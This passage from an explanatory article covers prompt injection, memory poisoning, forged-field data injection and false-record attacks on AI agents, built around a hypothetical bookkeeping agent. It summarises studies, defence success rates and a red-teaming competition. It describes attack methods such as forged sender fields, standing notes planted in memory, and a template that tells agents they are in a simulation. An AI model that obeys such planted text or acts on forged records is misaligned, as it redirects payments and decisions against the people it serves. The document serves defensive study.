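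In the hypothetical firm, the thief could write a message telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details as well as pay the invoice. If the firm lets the agent edit supplier records, that one message would put a false account number in the ledger without the thief needing a ledger login, and the edit history would show the agent as the author. Next month's payment would then go to the wrong account even if the agent didn't read the chat again.

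### How the harm persists through memory

A planted instruction normally stops having an effect when the conversation that contains it ends. But many agents can save notes for later use. A bookkeeping agent might note that its firm pays a certain supplier on Fridays, and the software would add that note to the model's input in future conversations.

The thief can use this too, by sending a message that presents the new account as a standing arrangement. Suppose the agent saves a note that this supplier's invoices go to the new account and need no further confirmation. A month later, the agent starts a new conversation and the software loads the note. The note may no longer include the head of purchasing's name or any sign that it came from a single chat message. The model now receives the retrieved text as part of the agent's own guidance, with less to indicate that it should be questioned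 than there was the first time.

The Einstein attack was a short-lived version of this. The planted cases stayed in the conversation until the employee asked a question that triggered them, and Zenity Labs found that they could still take effect five turns later. Other versions last longer. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that researchers at the security company Varonis combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's persistent memory to make it leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in or before August 2026.

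Planted instructions can also persist through skills. Embrace The Red notes that an agent able to create files can write a new skill and make it available to itself or to other agents. One planted message could in principle leave a file that several agents load, although Rehberger didn't demonstrate that whole sequence.

Memory makes recovery harder. Even if the firm discovered the hijacked login, reset the password and deleted the thief's message, the agent would still have its note about the new account. Someone would have to search everything the agent had saved since the break-in to find it. That is feasible if each note includes its provenance, a record of where the information came from and what influenced it. Without that record, the false note about the supplier's account looks the same as the true one about Fridays.

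## Can false records mislead an agent without any instruction?

In a false-data attack, the attacker gives the agent false facts and no command. For example, a thief with a ledger login and editing rights can replace the account number in a supplier's record with one of their own. They don't need to write anything to the agent, whereas the thief with the head of purchasing's chat login had to send a message telling it to pay a new account, which a filter or an alert colleague might have caught.

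Everything else about the payment is genuine, including the approval. The agent correctly carries out the task of paying the invoice, and the $48,200 goes to the thief.

Rules about whose instructions an agent may follow don't prevent this kind of error. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that every action an agent takes should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. This payment meets that requirement because the finance manager asked for it. The paper also proposes restricting data based on its source, but the account number came from the ledger, where the firm had told the agent to look.

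### The precedent in business email fraud

Criminals have used false records to mislead human bookkeepers for years. In business email compromise, a fraudster takes over or imitates an email account that a company trusts and uses it to redirect a payment. Commonly, the fraudster writes from a supplier's real mailbox to say that the supplier has changed banks.

The FBI received 24,768 complaints about this kind of fraud in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more. Losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. The true total is probably higher because, as CyberScoop points out, the figures rely entirely on what victims report. The figures also don't show how often an AI agent made the payment.

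In one case from the report, fraudsters got a city government in Oregon to wire more than $6 million in April 2025 to an account whose owner was also a scam victim. A month earlier, someone buying property in Missouri had sent $1.3 million to the same account after receiving wire instructions in an email that appeared to come from a title company. The FBI had already asked the receiving bank to freeze the account. When the city's money arrived, that bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the wire. The fraud came to light because of the receiving account's history, which a payer normally can't see.

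A changed ledger entry is harder to notice than a fraudulent email because it contains no request that might prompt a check. Many companies train their staff to phone the supplier when a message gives new bank details. The attack depends on the payer having only one source for those details, not on language models being unusually gullible. A human bookkeeper who read the altered record might well pay it too.

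### False facts compared with planted commands

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested invented news and planted commands on the same agent. The agent was a simple stock trader built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. It received market data and news for each of 15 US companies, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Invented news changed its decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, and planted commands in 14% of 3,000. Two invented reports of about 30 words each, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation, changed the decision for all 15 companies every time.

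Wang and Saxena's explanation is that the agent won't drop its goal just because some text tells it to, but its goal requires it to act on news. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent's goal requires it to act on account numbers.

The gap between 62% and 14% is probably somewhat too wide. A quarter of the planted commands tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have, so they couldn't work as intended. Without them, the figure for commands rises to 16%. The researchers also counted any change in the decision as a success, even if it wasn't the change an attacker would want, though in a separate set of tests 87% of the changes went in the intended direction. A bigger model helped only partly. GPT-4o resisted invented technical indicators completely, but invented events still misled it 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better.

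How a report looked mattered more than what it claimed. When the researchers removed a named source or a "breaking" tag from a report that had always worked, it never worked, although the claim was the same. An outsider has to imitate these signs of credibility, but someone who hijacks a trusted account already has them. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Wang and Saxena did not test hijacked news organisations but expect that including them would make the attack stronger.

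Real data sometimes protected the agent. A panel of invented indicators changed its decision 91% of the time when it would otherwise have held, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy. In the second case, the real indicators it had already received supported buying. The bookkeeping agent usually has no other data to counter a false account number, because it gets the supplier's number from a single ledger.

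### Forging a field on an honest platform

An outsider can't edit the ledger or forge a message's sender field, but may be able to make the model misread who sent a message. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent data injection.

The data an agent reads can be divided into two parts. Trusted data, $D_T$, is what the tool or service generates itself, such as an email's sender, ID number and field names. Untrusted data, $D_U$, is whatever an attacker can write, such as the email's subject and body. Both arrive in the same record. An agent told to act only on messages from the head of purchasing has to rely on $D_T$ to know which messages those are.

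Let $I$ stand for the instructions from the developer and user, $D_A$ for the attacker's text, and the sign $\Vert$ for embedding one text in another. In an instruction injection, the attacker's text sits in the untrusted data, but the model behaves almost as if it were part of the instructions:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In a data injection, the model receives the same kind of input but behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

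$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

The left side, which is what the software sends to the model, is the same in both formulas. The right sides differ in where $D_A$ appears. In the second formula $I$ is unchanged, so the agent keeps working on its user's task, but with facts that the attacker chose.

The attack exploits how language models read punctuation. Many tools return records in JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks and braces to show where each field begins and ends. Ordinary programs read these marks by exact rules. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the software creating the JSON puts a backslash before it so programs treat it as an ordinary character. A language model instead infers the structure from patterns in the text. If part of an email's body looks enough like the end of that email and the start of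 another, the model may read it as a second email from whatever sender the attacker named.

Older attacks that break out of a field, such as those on databases, need exactly the right characters. Choi and colleagues found that the wrong characters can still fool a model. When they replaced the real punctuation with lookalikes and unrelated symbols, the attack still worked on GPT-5.2 36% to 43% of the time. Whether the forgery formed a complete record mattered more. Across the models, complete fake records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests, while loose fake fields succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%.

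The researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a structured record and asked a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered with the attacker's value. In the main result for JSON, attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time. On simplified web pages, where the attacker could use the real punctuation, the range was 33.3% to 100%. All six models now have successors.

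The attack also worked on products people use. Three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, were vulnerable to a product review that contained a fake button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews would try to click that button to see more of them, and would press "Buy Now" instead. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) ran a command from a stranger's comment because they mistook the comment for advice from the project's maintainer. These agents could also approve malicious code without reading it, after mistaking the stranger's text for a record of a review they had already done.

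The coding agents asked for permission before running a command, but this was weak protection because the explanation they gave the user was based on the same misreading. The user would see a request to apply the maintainer's fix. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

### Defences that stopped commands but not forged data

Choi and colleagues then tested agents in a simulated office with email, chat, files and banking. They used 935 existing instruction injections and 108 new data injections, all against an agent running GPT-5.2. The instruction injections almost never worked. Their attack success rate, the share of attacks that reached the attacker's goal, was 0.2% with no added defence and no more than 0.7% with any of the defences. Data injections did much better:

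| Defence | What it does | Success rate of data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a second model to compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
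| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted text from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls by written policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

The scanner flagged about a third of the planted commands but none of the 108 forgeries, because a forged sender name doesn't look like a command. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the forgeries through. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one. The agent was doing what its user had asked, so comparing its actions with the request could reveal very little.

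Strict CaMeL stopped every attack, but it reduced utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent could still complete, to 36.5%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Using random field names kept utility at 83.3%. This defense worked when the attacker needed to fake a particular field, but not when the agent was adding up a whole list, because the agent included the fake entry in the total.

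### When the platform itself supplies the false field

This assumes that the platform has not been compromised. Choi and colleagues state that the agents, tools and outside services in their tests are benign, and that the attacker can only write content. The sender field in their email example is therefore correct, but the model misreads it. A model that read every record correctly would be safe from the attack.

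After a platform compromise, the sender field itself may be false. An outsider can only hope the model will respond as if it had received the input on the right side of the second formula. Someone who controls the chat platform can send that input by putting the false name directly in $D_T$, and a model that reads the record perfectly will then get the wrong sender.

The better defences in the table lose much of their value when the platform itself supplies a false sender. If the agent's software adds a random code to the name of each field it receives, it will add a valid code to the false sender field too. Strict CaMeL blocks a forgery by tracing it to a part of the record that the policy treats as untrusted, but the platform puts the false name in a trusted field. To block it, the firm would have to stop trusting the platform's own fields, and then the agent couldn't rely on any approval.

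A hijacked account also changes which fields an agent should trust. As long as only the firm's staff can edit the account number in the ledger, the agent has good reason to rely on it. Once a thief has a login with editing rights, the thief can change that number, while the field's name, format and position stay the same.

Other defences have the same gap. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) is more cautious than Choi and colleagues are, because it treats tools that connect to outside services as possibly compromised. But it assumes that retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering, which doesn't hold when a connector has been hijacked.

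### What false records did to trading agents

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested sources that really were false. They ran trading agents on a month of past US share prices, starting each with $5,000, and tampered with one component at a time.

In one test, a false connector replaced the one that supplied prices and news to a trading agent. It worked normally until a set date and then reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the connector reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. Both trades were reasonable responses to the prices the agent received, but neither the crash nor the rebound had happened. On the third day the agent did nothing, because it wrongly assumed it still owned the Apple shares.

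Another test changed only what agents learned about their own holdings, while the researchers' separate log of every trade stayed correct. One agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept receiving a record that it owned a certain stock, and it kept selling that stock. Its cash balance rose with every sale, but because the simulation allowed it to sell shares it didn't have, the number of shares it owed also kept growing. By the end of the month, its portfolio was worth about $1,930, a loss of 61%.

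A more flexible agent got the opposite false record, that it owned none of the stock, and kept buying more. The price happened to rise, so the agent ended the month up 9.8%, compared with 7.8% with accurate records. Anyone judging it by its returns would have thought it was doing well.

These are simulations of a single month, and the size of the loss depended on that month's market. But the same mechanism applies to bookkeeping. If an attacker changes the ledger so that a paid invoice appears unpaid, the agent may pay it again, possibly every time it checks. The bank's records would be correct, like the researchers' log, but that helps only if someone compares them with the ledger.

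A tool that has behaved well can still start returning false records. *Trust No Tool* (2026) points out that an agent usually can't check whether an outside tool is trustworthy and can only infer it from past use. The false trading connector gave correct answers until the attack's start date, much as the postmark-mcp connector worked as advertised for 15 versions.

### False records that explain away the warning signs

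A careful firm might have its agent compare account numbers across several documents before paying, but an attacker who can add records can supply an innocent reason for any mismatch. In one test from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent has to check invoices against lists of suppliers and purchase orders and report any that look fraudulent. Some of the invoices have the wrong bank account. The attack adds a note claiming that someone has already reviewed these mismatches and that they are left over from a change of banks. An agent that accepts the note will leave real fraud out of its report.

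The attacker also alters a skill file so that consulting the note becomes part of the agent's normal procedure, which means this isn't a pure false-data attack. In the bookkeeping firm, however, the thief might not need to alter any instructions. They could write "bank migration, reviewed" in the ledger's comment field beside the new account number, so that an agent that noticed the change would also see an explanation for it.

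False records in an agent's memory can also mislead it. *MemMorph* (2026) describes an attack that adds three records to an agent's long-term memory, disguised as technical facts, incident reports and company policies. The records make the attacker's preferred tool look like the sensible choice without ordering the agent to use any particular tool, and the agent then picks it for itself. In tests on ten models, the attack succeeded in up to 85.9% of cases. An investigator who searched the agent's memory for commands would have trouble finding the cause.

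### A platform with its own interests

The company that runs a platform can also abuse an agent's trust to sell its own products, without anyone breaking in. Suppose the accounting company also offers short-term loans, and adds text to its loan listing that encourages agents to recommend them. The bookkeeping agent has read in the chat that the firm is short of cash this month, so it suggests the loan to the finance manager and gives the shortage as the reason. The agent has then used information from a chat the accounting company has never seen to promote that company's loan.

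Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of steering in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* A provider could write only the content attached to its own product. It couldn't see the user's private information, change the agent's tools or alter the public facts about any product. The agent, running GPT-5, chose among three options for a user played by another language model. The researchers compared neutral product content with content containing directions for the agent, across three simulated environments and with six different models as the user.

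The directions made users more likely to accept the provider's product in all 18 combinations. In the environment with the largest effect, average acceptance rose from 9.5% to 86.9%, a gain of 77.4 percentage points. The average gains in the other two environments were 47.0 and 33.7 points.

The directions told the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it to the user's own needs, and offer help with adopting it. Connecting the product to the user's needs accounted for most of the gain beyond focus alone. With GPT-5 playing the user in that first environment, focus alone brought acceptance to 43.8%, and adding the personal connection raised it to 79.9%. Adding only offers of help to focus lowered acceptance from 43.8% to 34.0%. The provider didn't have to know anything about the user, because the agent could fill in the details from information it already had permission to read.

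Strictly speaking, this is instruction injection, since the product content contains directions and the facts about the products stay true. It belongs beside false-data attacks because a fact check would find nothing wrong. The provider did write the listing, the product has the listed features, and the user makes the final choice. The recommendation still abuses trust, because permission to describe a product doesn't include authority over the customer's agent.

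The gains have limits. Every product met the user's basic requirements, and users accepted the weaker ones less even when the agent had the full set of directions. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether defences would block the directions. Most importantly, all of the users were language models, and real people may be harder to persuade. The effect on final decisions was smaller in longer conversations, where the simulated user could object and the agent could answer, with full approval rising from 2 of 25 tasks to 6.

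## Can a model tell which instructions it should follow?

Suppose the head of purchasing writes in the finance channel, "The goods are here, please pay the $48,200 invoice today." The agent reads this instruction in a tool result and should act on it, because the firm told it to wait for this kind of message. To decide correctly, the agent has to answer three separate questions, which people often merge into the single question of whether to trust the message.

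### Authentication, authorisation and relevance

Authentication means establishing who wrote the text. Authorisation means establishing whether that person may order this action. An instruction is relevant if the current task calls for the action.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold. If an intern approves the invoice from their own account, the agent knows who wrote the message and the task calls for an approval, but the firm never let interns release payments. If the head of purchasing asks in the same channel for the customer list to be sent to a consultant, the request may be genuine and come from someone entitled to make it, but the finance manager asked the agent to pay an invoice, which doesn't involve the customer list. If a thief uses the head of purchasing's login to approve a fake invoice, only authentication fails, and it fails at the login page, before the agent has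 read anything.

An agent that never obeyed tool results would not pay the thief, but it would also ignore every real approval in the chat. The finance manager would have to read the chat and retype each approval for the agent, which is most of the work the firm wanted to hand over. If the agent were allowed to obey trusted senders, it would act on the real approvals but would also pay the thief.

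Keeping authorisation separate from authentication helps even when authentication has failed. The firm might let the head of purchasing approve invoices but not change where the money goes. A message in that person's name that gives a new bank account should then fail, whoever typed it. The thief could still approve a fake invoice, but would have to get it into the ledger first.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* allows for this kind of partial authority. If a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, the steps in the recipe are authorised, but only within the scope the user delegated. That scope can be hard to determine because firms usually describe it in ordinary language. For example, the instruction "Treat an approval in the finance channel as permission to pay" doesn't mention bank details, so the model has to work out whether an approval can include them.

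### The same sentence as a command and an attack

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably identify an attack by reading the planted instruction alone. One of its examples is a document that asks the reader to send the completed report to an address below. The agent should follow that request if the user wanted it to do whatever the document asks, but should treat it as content to summarise if the user wanted a summary. The sender matters too, since an email asking for details of a planned stock market listing may be routine from a colleague but an attack from someone else.

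They therefore classify each attack together with the user's task and the system around the agent. That system includes the trust label, which is set by the system's policy and marks whether a source counts as trusted. In their scheme, a trusted label doesn't make a source's content harmless or authorise every instruction in it. An attacker who poisons a trusted source also benefits from its label.

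This is a problem for any filter that examines only the incoming text. "Please pay the account below" appears in many legitimate invoices, and the filter can't check it against the task or the firm's policy. The model inside the agent is better placed because its input normally includes the system prompt and the user's request. It already has most of the information it needs, so developers need to get it to use that information properly.

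### What the developers' rules say

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, set out the basic approach, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above text from tools and web pages. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it conflicts. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated examples of both kinds. The model became much harder to attack, even with methods left out of the training, but it also refused some harmless requests. To simplify the training, they assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in text from browsing and tools. That rule works for a chatbot reading web pages, but it would stop the bookkeeping agent from accepting approvals.

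OpenAI's Model Spec, which puts tool outputs last in its own ranking, grew out of the same idea. Its first version, from 2024, already treated instructions in quoted text and tool outputs as information rather than orders, in a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

The October 2026 revision seems to have kept this ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found what OpenAI calls the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", which implies that tool output still has no authority of its own. He also notes that the document now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk from harmful instructions by users and developers.

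Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade press, adds that the guidance extends to context from tools. Allowing this suits office work better than a flat ban would, but it also gives planted text another way to influence the model. For example, a chat message with no authority to order a payment may still count as evidence that the finance manager would want it made.

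Anthropic takes a similar approach to tool results. The January 2026 text of Claude's constitution tells the model to treat instructions in emails, documents and tool outputs as information, not as directives. The model should still take into account that an email contains instructions when it works out what its principals want. It may also rely more on a well-established programming tool than on a low-quality website.

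This explains the honest approval well. The head of purchasing only informs the agent that they have approved the invoice. The agent pays because the firm instructed it, in the system prompt, to pay invoices with that approval, so the authority comes from the firm. The account helps much less with the thief's message, which is false but which the agent would also treat as information.

A written rule sets a target for training but doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

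### Training a model to separate instructions from data

StruQ (Chen et al., 2025) is a comparatively simple way to teach a model to distinguish the user's instructions from outside data. Software puts the instruction and the data in separate sections of the input, with reserved markers between them. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data so an attacker can't fake the boundary. Chen and colleagues then trained models on examples in which the data section contained a planted instruction and the correct answer ignored it.

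Their next method, SecAlign, trains the model on wrong answers as well as right ones. Each example pairs a response to the user's real request with a response that obeys the planted text, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign applied this method to larger open models, including one with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave untrusted input a separate role in the conversation.

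These methods train the model to treat text according to its position in the input. Position is a reasonable substitute for authorisation when the model should never follow instructions in the data section. In the bookkeeping firm, however, some text in the data section does carry delegated authority, and the training examples contain nothing like it. The training also does not address authentication. If the software puts the chat message in the data section, the model has no other evidence about who typed it.

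### Marking the origin of every token

Training of this kind doesn't change the model's internal design, so an attacker may find wording that the training examples didn't cover. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed the design. Their provenance-aware transformer attaches a number, called a ring, to every token. Ring 0 is the system prompt, ring 1 is the model's own earlier text, ring 2 is the user's input and anything else the firm treats as trusted, and ring 3 is untrusted outside content. The software around the model assigns rings based on where each piece of text came from and doesn't need to examine its content.

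A transformer, the type of network behind these models, turns each token into a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues add a second list that depends only on the ring:

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{E}_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha \, \mathbf{E}_{\text{org}}[r_i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $r_i$ is its ring, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that keeps the origin signal from fading as training changes the rest of the model. On its own this only tells the model where a token came from. The part that restrains the model acts on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ becomes

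$$a_{ij} = s_{ij} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The first term, $s_{ij}$, is the ordinary score, which depends on what the two tokens contain. The second comes from a four-by-four table, $B$, indexed by the two tokens' rings. Before the last stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set its entries to a large negative number, $-\delta$, wherever the model's own text or the user's text would draw on ring 3, and to zero everywhere else. Training then adjusts these values.

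The transformer exponentiates these scores to get weights, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Subtracting $\delta$ therefore multiplies an untrusted token's weight by $e^{-\delta}$ before the rescaling. If $\delta$ were 10, the weight would shrink by a factor of about 22,000. (Zhang and colleagues don't give the value they used.) An attacker's choice of words can change the first term but not the second, which depends on the ring.

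They tested this on four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 32.5% to about 0.7% on new examples of the kind used in training, and to 0.03% or less on three unfamiliar test sets. The same models trained on the same data without the ring components resisted familiar attacks about as well, but they did much worse against some unfamiliar ones. On one test set, 17.8% of attacks against one of these models succeeded. An optimiser with full access to the defended Llama model's weights succeeded in fewer than 2% of its attacks, compared with around half against the undefended model.

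Nearly all of this effect comes from the table $B$. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the finished Llama model, between 68% and 90% of attacks succeeded, far more than before they added any defence.

However, the results depend on convenient labels. In the training examples, and the test examples built the same way, only the planted sentence belongs to ring 3, while the document around it belongs to ring 2. A firm couldn't label its chat like that unless it already knew which sentence was the attack, so it would have to put whole messages, or the whole platform, in one ring. If it chose ring 3, the model would largely ignore the approval and the ledger's account number along with any attack, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content just as strongly. If it chose ring 2, the thief's message would be treated as trusted content.

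They suggest using more rings, or combining moderate suppression with a separate detector. They didn't test agents that use tools. Three of the four models did about as well as the originals on their check of general quality, but the prompts in that check didn't require the model to read an outside document. The check therefore gives little idea of how well the design would work for an agent whose main job is to read outside records.

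### Tracing an action back to the text behind it

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, leave the model free to read everything and step in when it is about to call a tool. Their system, AttnLocate, examines the model's attention to find which stretch of outside text, if any, guided the call. It then looks up who supplied that text. If $\hat\tau$ is the stretch it finds, $\rho(\hat\tau)$ its supplier, $\Pi$ the firm's policy on how much authority each supplier has, and $R_y$ the least authority that the call $y$ requires, AttnLocate treats the call as malicious when

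$$\Pi(\rho(\hat\tau)) < R_y$$

This design comes closest among those discussed here to making authorisation a separate step. The firm could let text from the chat platform trigger a search of the ledger but not a payment, since a mistaken search does little harm. It could also change that policy later without retraining the detector.

In tests on ten agent configurations, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. If an agent made 200 legitimate tool calls a week, AttnLocate would stop about 13 of them. It also needs access to the model's internal attention values, so a firm would have to run its own model or rely on the model's developer to offer the service.

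The firm still has to choose a value of $\Pi$ for its chat platform. If it sets the value high enough for real approvals to release payments, forged ones can release them too.

### Can training make models reliable enough?

People who think a model can tell may start from Chang and colleagues' own examples. If the same words are sometimes an order and sometimes an attack, they can argue, no fixed rule about wording will separate the two. On this view, the decision has to take account of the task, the sender and the firm's policy together, and language models are the only software that does this at all well. Chang and colleagues accept that insider threats and mislabelled sources still require a classifier "to exercise judgment".

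Models have also become much better at resisting planted commands. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added defence, resisted all 40 attacks that Chang and colleagues sampled from a widely used benchmark, and it completed all 40 of the users' tasks. That fits the 0.2% success rate of instruction injections in Choi and colleagues' tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, to find weaknesses that the company could fix before release. Developers no longer have to wait for human testers to think of each new attack. Firms could also judge models by the standard they apply to human bookkeepers, which is that mistakes be rare and small enough to tolerate, without a mathematical guarantee.

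The opposing view is that a model which reads everything as one stream of text can be made unlikely to obey the wrong part, but can't be guaranteed to ignore it. A measured failure rate is an average over the attacks that a tester chose, and a real attacker will choose others. Chang and colleagues had another model rewrite their 40 attacks so that each one concerned the user's own task, changed only the content of an action the user had asked for, and took effect only under a stated condition. The success rate rose from zero to 17.5%, or 7 of 40, against both GPT-5.6-Luna and Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, which its developers had trained specifically to resist such attacks. The sample is small, but the first two properties describe payment fraud rather well, since the thief wants the agent to make the requested payment and change only the account number.

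Low failure rates also add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.2%, it takes about 350 attempts to reach an even chance of at least one success. Someone would notice 350 strange messages in one finance channel, but an attacker who controlled the accounting platform could send one to each of 350 customers. The attempts wouldn't be independent, because text that works on one agent will often work on others that run the same model. An attacker could therefore test messages privately and send only the one that worked.

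Adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve the problem either, because the checker can also be attacked, as *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* points out. The paper adds that methods for detecting and removing planted instructions can't guarantee that they will find them all. People who want a guarantee usually look for it in the software outside the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one such design, in which the part that can call tools never reads untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a tool call, though it can still make an answer wrong.

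The sceptics have the stronger case on guarantees. Even the provenance-aware transformer, with labels far more precise than a firm could supply, let through a fraction of a percent of attacks. Whether a model is reliable enough depends partly on the action. A failure rate that would be acceptable for summarising the finance channel could be much too high for scheduling payments from it. But the sceptics' approach also needs well-trained models, because even when software outside the model limits which tools the agent can call, a model still has to read the invoice and report its contents.

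### Honest labels on a dishonest platform

This dispute is mostly about text from outsiders, which a well-informed reader could recognise as having no authority. After a platform compromise, the reader's information is wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't control how the software assigns rings. The thief in the finance channel doesn't need that control, because the firm's software correctly labels the message as coming from the chat platform. The platform's statement about who wrote the message is false, but the label doesn't cover authorship.

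Better judgment wouldn't close the gap. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives a strict definition of good judgment, in which $J(q, d)$ is the agent's decision when the user asks $q$ and the outside data is $d$. If an attacker adds some text $\delta$ that makes no difference to the right answer, such as a boast in a product listing, the decision shouldn't change:

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

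A model could meet this standard every time and still pay whatever account a hijacked ledger listed, because the supplier's account number affects the right answer.

The forged approval gives the model even less evidence of fraud. Suppose the thief copies the wording of an earlier approval. The chat platform records a valid login, and the firm's software gives the message the same trust label as every other message in the channel. The model then receives exactly the same tokens and labels as if the head of purchasing had typed the message, so no training can make it respond differently to the forgery.

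## How often do these attacks succeed in tests, and what do the tests leave out?

Published success rates for planted instructions range from zero to 100%, depending on the model, where the instructions appear and how hard the attacker tries. Nearly all these rates come from tests in which the attacker is an outsider, so they are only a rough guide to attacks by someone who has stolen the head of purchasing's login.

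### How a test works

A test case combines a legitimate task with a goal that the tester plants. For the bookkeeping agent, the task might be to pay the $48,200 invoice, and the planted goal might be to send $500 to a stranger. The tester puts a request for the $500 in something the agent will read during the task, then runs the agent. The attack succeeds if the stranger gets the money, and the agent does its job if the supplier gets paid. Both can happen in the same run. An agent that refused to do anything would have an attack success rate of 0%, but its utility would also be 0%, so neither score means much without the other.

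Many researchers use AgentDojo, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has four simulated settings, called suites. In the Slack suite, the agent reads channels, sends messages and can invite people to the workspace. In the Banking suite, it reads bills and can send money. Chang and colleagues count 105 cases in Slack and 144 in Banking when every task is paired with every planted goal. The bookkeeping agent roughly combines these two settings, but AgentDojo runs each suite separately, so it has no case in which a chat message releases a bank payment.

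The success rate also depends on how testers decide whether an attack succeeded. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the files and terminal output that 19 models read while doing software work, and collected 41,824 attack runs. A language model that reviewed the record of each run classified 19.6% of the attacks as successful on average, while automatic checks for traces such as changed files found 15.4%. Success rates for the 19 tested models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% by the language model's count.

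### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts, or 8,648, succeeded.

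Each participant could write text in one fixed place, such as an email or a product review. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave a final reply that didn't reveal it. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). All of these models now have successors. The most vulnerable type of agent was the type that works by calling tools, as the bookkeeping agent does, with an attack success rate of 4.82%.

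Even when few attempts succeed, the chance that at least one does can be high. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. For every model, the number of successes kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were still finding attacks that worked when the competition closed.

These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a real firm. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the average includes attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker would do better than the average.

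Attacks that beat a strong model also tended to work on other models. When the researchers reran the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, beat nine models across 21 scenarios with only small wording changes. An attacker targeting many companies' agents can therefore develop a text on one model and expect it to work on some others.

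### A test on real chat accounts

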